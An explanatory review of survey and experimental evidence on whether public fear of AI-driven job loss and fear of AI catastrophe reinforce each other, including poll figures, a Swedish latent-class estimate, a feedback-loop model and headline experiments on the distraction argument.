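# How fear of AI job loss and existential AI dread reinforce each other

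## What are the two fears, and what would it mean for one to feed the other?

People have many worries about artificial intelligence (AI), including deepfake scams and surveillance. Job-loss fear is the worry that AI will take people's jobs. Catastrophe fear is the worry that AI will cause human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or a comparable disaster. Some people hold both fears, and one possible explanation is that each strengthens the other.

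The two dangers are different enough that experts often treat them separately. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, classes loss of control as a malfunction of AI systems and labour-market effects as systemic risks. *'I think I have AI anxiety'* (Blashki, 2026), a doctor's description of worried patients, similarly separates disruption of work and identity from AI agents "taking over". Blashki thinks an AI apocalypse is not an everyday worry for most people. Campaigners sometimes join the two dangers. The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition to ban the development of such systems, lists human economic obsolescence and possible extinction in the same sentence.

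### Job-loss fear

Job-loss fear can be personal, about one's own job or intended career, or societal, about many people's jobs. Some of the computer science students interviewed for *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expressed personal fear when they said that they could not keep up with AI and that it was replacing the junior developer roles that new graduates used to apply for. Young Americans express societal fear when they tell pollsters that AI will take jobs, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that they are growing more concerned.

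A plumber may expect AI to eliminate the office jobs in her town but feel quite safe in her own, so a poll about jobs in general is a poor guide to how many people fear losing theirs.

Losing a job can mean losing more than income. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India. One fifth of workers would keep their job even if offered a guaranteed income of 120% of their pay to leave it, and one third valued their work mainly for its own sake. For people like these, losing work would mean losing a purpose, and that worry could plausibly grow into a bleaker view of the future as a whole. This also makes the two fears harder to measure separately, because someone who agrees that "AI leaves no place for people like me" could be expressing either.

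### Catastrophe fear and its vocabulary

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes catastrophic and existential risks as those that arise when AI capabilities outrun the safeguards, with consequences that are widespread, severe and hard to reverse. A central scenario is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's direction and people have no way to regain control.

Debates about such scenarios usually focus on two levels of capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans in essentially all domains.

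Definitions of AGI vary in the details. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken of a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises that definition as not truly general, partly because it seems to leave out physical tasks.

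Forecasters tend to define their AI milestones by jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Model, another forecasting effort, includes a milestone short of AGI called the "Automated Coder". *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines it as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

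Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, someone who expects AGI by 2030 also expects that employers could replace most desk workers by then. Expecting catastrophe requires further assumptions about whether people could control such systems and what the systems would do if people could not.

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, and a short timeline puts the arrival within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel in April and May 2026. Assuming that AGI comes before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of accurate predictions) in 2047. Many people who follow AI closely expect it much sooner. Forecasters also revise their timelines in both directions. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their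 AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026.

A catastrophe estimate, often called "p(doom)", is the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe. These estimates are hard to compare because people differ on what counts as doom, what period they consider, and whether they assume someone builds AGI. For example, in 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but the chance of human extinction at about 20%.

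### Belief and feeling

Each fear has two parts, a belief and a feeling. The belief is a forecast, with or without a number, and the feeling is the experience of living with the danger. For catastrophe fear, the feeling is existential dread, a lasting unease about whether there is a future. The invented cases below show the four combinations.

| | Belief | Feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Job-loss fear | A paralegal thinks it 70% likely that AI will do most of her work within five years. | A paralegal reads job listings every night with a knot in his stomach, though he could not say how likely he is to lose his post. |
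| Catastrophe fear | A statistician puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% and sleeps well. | A student who has never put a number on it cannot shake the sense that there will be no world to grow old in. |

Psychologists who study job insecurity have long made this distinction. *The Impact of Job Insecurity on Organisational Citizenship Behaviour and Task Performance* calls the perceived threat "cognitive" job insecurity and the worry or anxiety about it "affective" job insecurity. Researchers still disagree about whether the distinction is useful, as *Measurement invariance of cognitive and affective job insecurity* notes, but a study of workers in Serbia, *Intolerance of Uncertainty and Fear of COVID-19*, offers some evidence for it. The judged likelihood of losing a job correlated only slightly with the felt intensity of the threat, and the felt threat predicted distress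 much better.

Information can also change people's beliefs without much changing how they feel. In the March 2024 experiment behind UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, researchers told randomly chosen groups that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Hearing any of these dates made people more aware of the risk of automation, but only 2060, oddly the most distant, significantly raised their worry about losing jobs.

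The feeling need not amount to illness. Blashki's patient felt a persistent unease but had no panic attacks or clinical anxiety. Some clinical researchers have proposed the name "Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction" for a more severe mix of helplessness, worthlessness and fear of job loss, though *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) notes that it is not a formal diagnosis.

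"One fear raises the other" can describe different events. A lawyer who watches AI draft good contracts may calmly raise her estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which is a change of belief. A man who already loses sleep over his job may start to imagine catastrophe more vividly without thinking it any more likely. Someone who measures only catastrophe estimates would miss the second change.

### Six possible relations

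Reinforcement is a causal relation in which a rise in one fear raises the other. It is mutual only if it runs both ways. The main possibilities are:

- Job-loss fear raises catastrophe fear. A translator sees AI take over her trade, decides that the people who warned about its power were right, and starts to believe their warnings about extinction too.
- Catastrophe fear raises job-loss fear. A man who comes to believe that AI could overpower humanity concludes that it could certainly do his accounts.
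- Both of these happen, so the reinforcement is mutual.
- A common cause raises both fears, and neither affects the other. General anxiety is one candidate. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, describes a study in which more neurotic and lonelier people tended to take a less favourable view of AI's large-scale impact. Belief in rapid AI progress is another candidate.
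- One fear crowds out the other, because attention to one danger lowers concern about the other. Some critics of extinction warnings fear this effect. WordDisk, reposting a University of Zurich release, repeats their complaint that such warnings may distract from harms AI is already causing.
- There is no link.

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once. A belief in rapid AI progress could raise both fears, while limited attention could mean that worrying more about one leaves less room to worry about the other. A survey would show only the combined effect.

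### What evidence can tell them apart

A correlation between the two fears cannot show that one feeds the other. Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, surveyed 1,151 adults and found that anxiety about job replacement and fear of an AI revolt were distinct but correlated at 0.417, which means they share about 17% of their variance. That is consistent with reinforcement in either direction, but also with a common cause. There is some reason to suspect a common cause, because almost every pair of the nine attitudes measured in the survey had a significant positive correlation. Even willingness to learn about AI correlated with general anxiety about it, at 0.609. Perhaps some respondents agreed more readily with statements about AI.

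A larger survey does not remove the difficulty. *Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) proved that three different explanations of a pattern of yes-or-no answers can be mathematically equivalent. In the first, a hidden common cause produces the answers. In the second, the answers influence each other. In the third, the answers are unrelated, and the pattern comes from how people entered the sample. This third problem could affect a poll about AI if people who were enthusiastic or pessimistic about it in every respect were keen to respond, while people with mixed views ignored it. The two fears would then appear to go together even if they were unrelated in the wider population.

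Interventions can distinguish between explanations that correlations alone cannot. Epskamp, Maris and colleagues (2016), in *Network Psychometrics*, give the example of insomnia and feelings of worthlessness, two symptoms of depression. If the symptoms act on each other, a treatment that directly affects only sleep should also change the feelings of worthlessness. If a hidden condition causes both symptoms, the treatment will leave those feelings unchanged. For AI, researchers could give randomly chosen people a message that raises one fear and then measure the other. The table shows the result expected under each relation, assuming that each fear can crowd out the other.

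| Relation | Ordinary survey | After raising only job-loss fear | After raising only catastrophe fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-loss fear raises catastrophe fear | Positive correlation | Catastrophe fear rises | Job-loss fear stays the same |
| Catastrophe fear raises job-loss fear | Positive correlation | Catastrophe fear stays the same | Job-loss fear rises |
| Mutual reinforcement | Positive correlation | Catastrophe fear rises | Job-loss fear rises |
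| Common cause | Positive correlation | Catastrophe fear stays the same | Job-loss fear stays the same |
| Crowding out | Negative correlation | Catastrophe fear falls | Job-loss fear falls |
| No link | No correlation | Catastrophe fear stays the same | Job-loss fear stays the same |

It is hard to raise one fear without directly raising the other. *Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace* reports a randomised experiment with 314 people in which stories about AI controlling humans raised anxiety about losing jobs to it. This is evidence that the stories caused the anxiety, but stories about machines in charge of people are partly about who does the work, so they may have raised job-loss fear directly rather than through fear of catastrophe.

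Researchers can also test this by interviewing the same people repeatedly. They check whether people's job-loss fear in March predicts a change in their catastrophe fear by June, allowing for their catastrophe fear in March, and then run the same check in the other direction. *On the Reciprocal Relationship between Quantitative and Qualitative Job Insecurity and Outcomes* applies this kind of design to job insecurity. Repeated interviews can follow fears over months, which a single message cannot, but they are weaker evidence of cause. A striking AI release in April might raise job-loss fear at once and catastrophe fear some weeks later, and the data would look as if one fear had caused the other.

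### Why a two-way link need not spiral

The phrase "reinforce each other" suggests a spiral, in which worry about work feeds dread about the future, which feeds worry about work, and so on upwards. Two equations show when that would happen:

J = u + bD

D = v + cJ

J is the level of job-loss fear and D is the level of catastrophe fear. The term u stands for everything else that drives job-loss fear, such as layoffs at a person's firm, and v for everything else that drives catastrophe fear. A one-unit rise in D raises J by b, and a one-unit rise in J raises D by c. If the two fears reinforce each other, b and c are both positive. If one fear crowds out the other, at least one of b and c is negative. If the fears only share a common cause, b and c are zero, but u and v rise together.

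Suppose that b = 0.3 and c = 0.2. These numbers are illustrative and come from no study. News of layoffs raises J by 1. D rises by 0.2 in response, which adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to J. That adds 0.012 to D, which adds 0.0036 to J, and the steps soon become too small to matter. The total rise in J is

1 + bc + (bc)² + … = 1/(1 − bc) = 1/0.94 ≈ 1.06

The loop adds only about 6 percent to the original shock. D rises by c/(1 − bc), or about 0.21, and nearly all of that comes from the first step. D would still rise by 0.20 if catastrophe fear had no effect on job-loss fear. With links this weak, most of the effect is a one-way spillover.

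The loop greatly amplifies a shock only when both links are strong. The original shock doubles when bc is 0.5, which requires links of about 0.7 in each direction. With both links at 0.9, the shock grows to more than five times its original size. If bc reaches 1, the sum grows without limit, and fear would keep rising until something outside the equations stopped it.

The effect of one fear on the other may not be linear. Epskamp and colleagues note that weakly connected symptoms respond roughly in proportion to a shock, while strongly connected ones can have tipping points. In their comparison, it might take the death of a spouse to push a person with weakly connected symptoms into depression, while an annoying phone call could be enough for someone whose symptoms are strongly connected. So even if the average effect is small, the two fears could keep intensifying each other in a few people.

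If b or c is above zero, there must be some mechanism by which one fear increases the other. One candidate is a shared messenger, a person or organisation that publicly predicts both large job losses and a risk of catastrophe. Another is seeing AI automate one's own field, which may make larger forecasts easier to believe. A third is short timelines, since a person who expects AGI within a few years may doubt both that a career is worth starting and that there will be a future to have it in.

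## Do the same people hold both fears?

Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI will cut jobs, and most also say they are concerned that it could threaten humanity. Since both groups are majorities, some people must hold both views. It is harder to establish whether people with one fear are more likely than those without it to have the other, as we would expect if the fears reinforced each other or shared a cause.

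### How common each fear is

Most of the poll evidence about jobs concerns fear of job losses across society. Park reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026, in which 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%, which puts them level with people aged 30 to 64. Among people aged 65 and over, it was 63%.

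Fear of losing one's own job to AI seems to be less common. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys, found that only a minority in each country worried about AI replacing them personally, although people generally thought AI more likely to raise unemployment than lower it.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives one of the highest recent figures for fear of catastrophe. In September 2026, 38% of US adults were very concerned and another 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A Politico poll earlier that month also found that a majority saw such a danger, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) put that majority at 63%, which The Express Tribune's *Majority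 of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) rounded to about two-thirds.

Other questions produce much lower numbers. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. That poll ended in early June, before a series of public warnings about AI in September, so part of the gap could be a real change in opinion. But the wording probably matters a lot. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can reasonably be "very concerned" and still call it unlikely. Some of the people who told Quinnipiac they were concerned may also have been thinking of human misuse. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

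Separate polls cannot show exactly how many people hold both fears, and the range they allow also depends on which questions are compared. If the same people had answered both the Pew question on jobs (71%) and the Quinnipiac question on survival (73%), at least 44% would have given both answers, because the two figures add up to 144%. That minimum would hold even if people with one fear were less likely to have the other. If the answers were unrelated, the overlap would be about 52% (0.71 × 0.73). With the 27% from Jain's poll in place of Quinnipiac's 73%, the overlap could be anywhere from 0% to 27%.

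A single poll that covers both topics is a better start. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports one from September 2026, in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and many were also concerned about jobs. But two totals from one sample, like totals from separate samples, don't show how many people hold both fears. That requires cross-tabulating the two answers, and pollsters usually break answers down by other variables. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), for example, asked more than 1,300 US adults about AI in each of two waves and split the results by party, age and use of AI. Such tables can show that one group worries more than another about each danger, but not whether the same members of the group worry about both.

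### How strongly the fears go together

A few surveys have compared individual people's answers. *Study Report*, by Travis M., surveyed 403 US adults for the website Clearer Thinking in October 2025. Participants rated 16 possible concerns, presented in random order, from "not at all concerned" (0) to "extremely concerned" (4). The concerns included the large-scale replacement of human labour and superintelligence, which the study described as an AI that could shape civilisation in ways harmful to humanity. Others included autonomous weapons, low-quality AI content and romances with chatbots.

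All 120 pairs among the 16 concerns correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.48. A factor analysis, which looks for underlying quantities that could explain many answers, found one dominant factor that accounted for about half of the variance. Travis M. treats these results as two separate pieces of evidence that people have a general level of concern about AI, but they are closer to one. If every pair correlated at exactly 0.48, a single factor would account for (1 + 15 × 0.48)/16, or 51%, of the variance.

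People who worry about AI's effect on jobs also tend to worry about its effect on most other things. But the average person in the study ranked job elimination fourth and superintelligence thirteenth, so the two concerns differ in strength.

An older and larger survey had a similar result. In May 2024, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*) asked 1,330 US adults how worried they were about eight outcomes of AI. These included AI threatening a job they had trained for and enjoyed, robots becoming conscious, and kindergarten children learning to read from robots that look like kittens. The answers were consistent enough to form a single scale, with a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.87. For eight items, that implies an average correlation between items of roughly 0.46, almost the same as in the Clearer Thinking study. However, the item about conscious robots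 only loosely measures fear of catastrophe, because a conscious robot could be harmless.

Questionnaires that measure AI anxiety have the same weakness. The widely used Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale has 21 items in four groups, and *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* gives examples. The job-replacement group includes a fear that AI will replace "someone's job", which is a societal fear. The group that sounds closest to catastrophe, "AI configuration", covers whether people find humanoid AI scary. Someone could find a humanoid robot creepy without expecting it to end civilisation, so a correlation between these two groups would be weak evidence about existential dread. The fear of an AI revolt that Uğur and Dursun measured is closer to existential dread, and its correlation with job-replacement anxiety, 0.417, was no higher than the averages in the two American surveys.

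That comparison is weak evidence against a special link between the two fears. If they reinforced each other while other worries about AI remained separate, they should correlate more strongly than most pairs of AI worries. These figures don't suggest that they do, but the scales and samples differ too much for a firm conclusion.

### A worked example from Sweden

A Swedish survey makes it possible to estimate the size of the overlap. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults, and 1,026 took part between June and October 2024. Respondents said whether AI would lead to various outcomes. Of those who answered, 40.9% expected a very large increase in unemployment, and 33.9% expected superintelligent machines that humans could not control. The survey measured these beliefs but not how people felt about them.

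The researchers then used latent class analysis, a method that sorts respondents into groups with similar patterns of answers. They used five questions, on unemployment, democracy, living standards, medicine and superintelligence, and found three groups:

- Optimists (46.65% of respondents) mostly expected benefits. The model gives a member of this group a 21.25% chance of expecting mass unemployment and a 10.96% chance of expecting uncontrollable superintelligence.
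- Ambivalents (42.20%) mostly expected medical advances but also serious harm. Their chances were 70.17% for mass unemployment and 65.24% for uncontrollable superintelligence.
- Sceptics (11.16%) expected little change of any kind. Their chance of expecting mass unemployment was 7.84%.

The sceptics' figure for superintelligence can be calculated from the other groups' figures. The optimists contribute 0.4665 × 10.96%, or 5.1 percentage points, to the overall 33.9%, and the ambivalents contribute 0.4220 × 65.24%, or 27.5 points. That leaves about 1.3 points for the sceptics, or about 11% of their group.

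We can calculate the overlap from these figures if we assume, as the latent class model already does, that within each group a person's answer to one question is independent of their answer to any other. Among ambivalents, for instance, those who expect mass unemployment are no more likely than the rest to expect uncontrollable superintelligence. The share of ambivalents who expect both is then 0.7017 × 0.6524, or about 46%. The table applies this calculation to 1,000 typical respondents, with rounding.

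| Group | People | Expect mass unemployment | Expect uncontrollable superintelligence | Expect both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 467 | 99 | 51 | 11 |
| Ambivalents | 422 | 296 | 275 | 193 |
| Sceptics | 112 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 404 | 339 | 205 |

Swedes who expected AI to cause mass unemployment were more than twice as likely as other Swedes to expect it to escape human control. Of the 404 people who expected mass unemployment, 205 (51%) also expected uncontrollable superintelligence, compared with 134 (22%) of the 596 who did not expect mass unemployment.

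The estimate does not depend much on the sceptics' figure. If that figure were zero, the two percentages would be about 50% and 21%. If it were 28%, the sceptics' chance of expecting AI to damage democracy, they would be 51% and 25%. The independence assumption matters more. Fors Connolly and colleagues found that the model fitted the data acceptably, but answers to one pair of questions were still noticeably related within the groups. If that pair was unemployment and superintelligence, the real gap could be larger or smaller than the estimate. The 25% response rate is another source of uncertainty, since people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply.

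Calculated the other way round, about 60% of those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence also expected mass unemployment, compared with 30% of the rest. The model cannot show that the two expectations have a common cause, because it assumes one by attributing every connection between answers to group membership.

### What might a common cause be?

The surveys contain some clues about plausible common causes. The main candidates are general anxiety, a habit of answering survey questions in a certain way, distrust of institutions, and a belief that AI is progressing fast.

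**General anxiety.** Some people worry about nearly everything. In an older YouGov poll on nine possible causes of human extinction, including nuclear weapons and an alien invasion, one in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned about all nine. Such people would probably also worry about their jobs, which would make the two AI fears look connected. That is too few people to account for all the concern about AI in recent polls, and 17% were not concerned about any of the nine. Milder anxiety could still contribute, consistent with the link between neuroticism and gloomier views of AI that Hedrih describes. The surveys by Travis M., by Palm and colleagues and by Fors Connolly and colleagues did not measure general anxiety, so we cannot tell from them how much of the correlation would remain after accounting for it.

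Some of the average correlation of 0.48 in the Clearer Thinking study may come only from how people use a five-point scale. All 16 items asked about concern, with higher numbers always meaning more of it, so a person who tends to pick high numbers would look worried about everything.

The Swedish survey is less vulnerable because it asked about good outcomes as well as bad ones. Someone inclined to say that AI "will" do things would expect both higher living standards and mass unemployment, but only 30% of the ambivalents expected a major improvement in living standards, compared with 60% of the optimists. None of the sceptics expected living standards to improve and few expected mass unemployment, so a habit of saying "will not" might explain how some of them answered. However, they are a small group, and most of the overlap between the two fears comes from the ambivalents.

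Palm and colleagues measured faith in science by asking whether it can overcome almost any problem or tends to replace old problems with new ones. People with less faith in science were more concerned about AI, even after controlling for factors such as gender, income, religion and party. Moving from one end of this seven-point question to the other was associated with a difference of about one point on the seven-point concern scale, which is fairly large for a question that does not mention AI. Support for caution also strongly predicted concern, but that question asked whether scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI applications. Agreeing with that is close to saying that AI is worrying, so the result explains less than it seems to.

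Distrust of political institutions may also play a part. Jacobs found that people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more likely to see the political system as "rigged", especially if they valued their work for reasons other than pay. He did not measure fear of catastrophe, and he notes when discussing a different result that general pessimism could explain such associations. In Sweden, 69% of the ambivalents expected AI to seriously damage democracy, compared with 14% of the optimists, so people who expect both mass unemployment and uncontrollable machines tend to expect political decline too. A person who doubts that governments or companies will manage AI well has a reason to expect all three. Most Americans say they have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so distrust could be a common cause of these fears for many people.

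**Belief in fast progress.** The Swedish data partly support this explanation. Among people who expected both mass unemployment and uncontrollable superintelligence, those who expected one sooner also tended to expect the other sooner, with a correlation of 0.51. But the expected date of mass unemployment correlated more strongly, at 0.59, with the expected date of a major improvement in living standards. People seem to have a general sense of how fast AI will change the world and apply it to good and bad outcomes alike.

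This explains when people expect the dangers better than whether they expect them. If belief in powerful AI were the main reason for holding both fears, the ambivalents should have been at least as confident as the optimists that AI would bring medical breakthroughs, but they were less confident, at 81% against 96%. They differ from the optimists mainly in expecting AI's effects to be bad, which fits distrust or pessimism better than it fits a high opinion of what AI can do.

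Demographic differences are a less promising explanation. Travis M. tested 12 characteristics, including age, education, income, religion, politics and self-rated knowledge of AI. Together they accounted for only 8% of the variation in people's average concern. Women and more spiritual people were slightly more concerned, while self-rated knowledge made no detectable difference.

Politics may matter more now than it did then. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026, the figure was 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. If views about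 jobs also come to divide by party, party loyalty will become another common cause of both fears, and the correlation between them could rise without either affecting the other.

### People who hold only one fear

The Swedish estimate implies that, out of 1,000 people, about 205 expected both mass unemployment and uncontrollable superintelligence. More people, about 333, expected only one of the two (199 mass unemployment and 134 uncontrollable superintelligence). The largest group, about 462, expected neither.

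Someone could plausibly expect AI to cause mass unemployment but not an existential catastrophe. Software that drafts contracts and answers customers' calls could put many people out of work without threatening human control.

The 134 are more puzzling, because machines clever enough to escape all human control could presumably do most human jobs. Some of these people may think that employers will keep workers on anyway, or that new jobs will replace the old ones. Others may picture an AI takeover as a military disaster that has little to do with work. Many probably have not compared their answers. In the same survey, only 28.4% said that AI would ever perform all types of jobs as well as humans, while 33.9% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. So at least 5% of respondents expected AI to surpass human intelligence and escape control, but not to match people at every job. Their fear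 of catastrophe cannot have come from a belief that AI would be able to do everyone's work.

The two fears also differ in timing. About 28% of respondents expected mass unemployment within ten years, but fewer than 10% expected uncontrollable superintelligence by then. Most Swedes who expected both therefore thought mass unemployment would come well before uncontrollable superintelligence. People may feel little dread about a danger that seems decades away, even if they firmly expect it.

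Belief without much feeling also appears in the American data. In the poll that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but more than nine in ten of them (25% of all voters) did not name AI as one of their two most important issues. This suggests that many people who would count as fearful in a poll are not preoccupied with catastrophe. They may still feel dread but think that politicians can do nothing about AI, or have an urgent problem with rent or medical bills.

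Age affects what kind of worry people have. In a May 2026 poll, YouGov (2026) found that young adults were more likely than older Americans to worry about AI replacing jobs they depended on, yet also more likely to believe that AI would bring economic gains for everyone. Pew's oldest respondents, by contrast, were the least likely to expect fewer jobs, but 59% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the highest share of any age group. Many of them have retired, so their concern is probably not about their own jobs.

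People's fear of losing their own jobs may be less closely tied to fear of catastrophe than their fear of job loss across society is. The Clearer Thinking and Swedish survey questions were about jobs in general, and Travis M. found that people's worries about society often differ from their worries about themselves. At the start of his study, 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. Someone who thinks AI is bad for the world in general could easily give worried answers about both unemployment and superintelligence while feeling secure at work.

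YouGov found in 2025 that more Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race than in March of that year, while fewer expected it to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. The two fears could still reinforce each other if something else, such as good experiences with AI at work, lowered job-loss fear by more than the rise in catastrophe fear raised it. But any such effect was too weak to keep the two moving together across the country.

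## Does a warning about one danger raise fear of the other?

Unlike surveys, experiments can test cause and effect. Researchers have given randomly chosen people messages about AI and then measured their concern about its dangers. The largest of these projects tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, which would be the opposite of reinforcement.

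### The distraction argument

Critics of extinction warnings often made this claim in 2023, when governments began to take the warnings seriously. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that called extinction narratives fearmongering and argued for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It also describes a *Washington Post* article in which critics compared such claims to religion.

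The argument that one danger distracts from another can be about institutions or about people's feelings. An agency with twenty staff, for example, cannot spend the same hours on extinction and on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an institutional argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can leave documented harms less visible. This could be true even if the public worried about those harms as much as before.

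The version about feelings matters more for the link between the two fears. It draws on what psychologists call the "finite pool of worry", the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they become more worried about one risk they become less worried about others. The psychologist Elke Weber applied this idea to climate change in a 2006 article. If the idea is right, a warning about extinction should lower fear of job loss.

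The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test the idea, because a frightening new danger arrived while many people were already worried about the climate. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. It found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants saw climate change as a bigger threat than COVID-19. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) examined worry and attention separately. Attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose, but the study did not find a matching fall in worry.

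These studies had no comparison group that escaped the pandemic, so worry about the climate might have grown faster without it. Still, they are evidence against the idea that people have a small, fixed pool of worry. Fear of one AI danger seems even less likely to crowd out fear of another, because a news story about one can easily bring the other to mind, while a story about a virus has little to do with the climate.

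### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They ran the experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

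Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate risks, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The experiments used up to three kinds of question:

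- Capability: how likely is it that AI will cause this, or be capable of causing it?
- Likelihood: how likely is it to happen within the next ten years?
- Impact: how significant would it be if it happened?

The February experiment asked only about capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that people might be mixing likelihood and impact in their answers, so in May they asked about each separately. The June experiment included all three questions.

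The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. The last column gives the p-value, corrected for the number of tests. It measures how easily chance alone could produce a result this strong. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction, three or four would be expected to look significant at the usual 5% threshold even if the headlines had no effect.

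| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks, capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
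| Immediate risks, capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks, impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. The effect was about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale and appeared in both February and June. This change in belief does not show whether anyone felt more dread.

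The headlines had no consistent effect on ratings of immediate risks. Six of the seven estimates are positive, but only the one from February is clearly distinguishable from chance after the correction. According to the distraction argument, reading about the end of humanity might well make a biased hiring program seem less important. The best evidence for this is the single negative estimate, from May, but that drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and did not recur in June, when the sample was larger.

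Participants also rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. So the headlines did not make extinction most people's top concern.

The control group read nothing, so part of the effect could come from reading any five stories about AI. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and were balanced by gender and ideology but may not be representative in other ways. They also read the headlines only once. Someone who sees extinction warnings every day for a month might become more afraid or start ignoring them.

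### What about jobs in particular?

Hoes and Gilardi's participants found job losses among the most pressing harms, along with bias, misinformation and ethical problems. These remained the top concerns even among people who had just read about existential threats. But the table's estimates cover immediate risks as a category, and the article reports no separate effect on concern about jobs. A rise in worry about jobs could have cancelled out a fall in worry about bias, or the reverse.

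A stable ranking also doesn't mean that worry was stable. Suppose someone rates her fear of job losses at 8 out of 10 and of extinction at 4, then changes these to 7 and 5 after reading the headlines. She now fears job losses less and extinction more, but she still ranks job losses first.

The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that extinction warnings do not greatly reduce concern about AI's present harms in general, but they are only indirect evidence about fear of job loss.

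### Why "no distraction" is weaker than "reinforcement"

If catastrophe warnings do not lower job-loss fear, they might still leave it unchanged, and reinforcement requires them to raise it. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites Hoes and Gilardi's work to support the view that worries about AI tend to go together. The experiments are much better evidence that one worry does not reduce the other than that the two go together. Hoes made a more cautious claim in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

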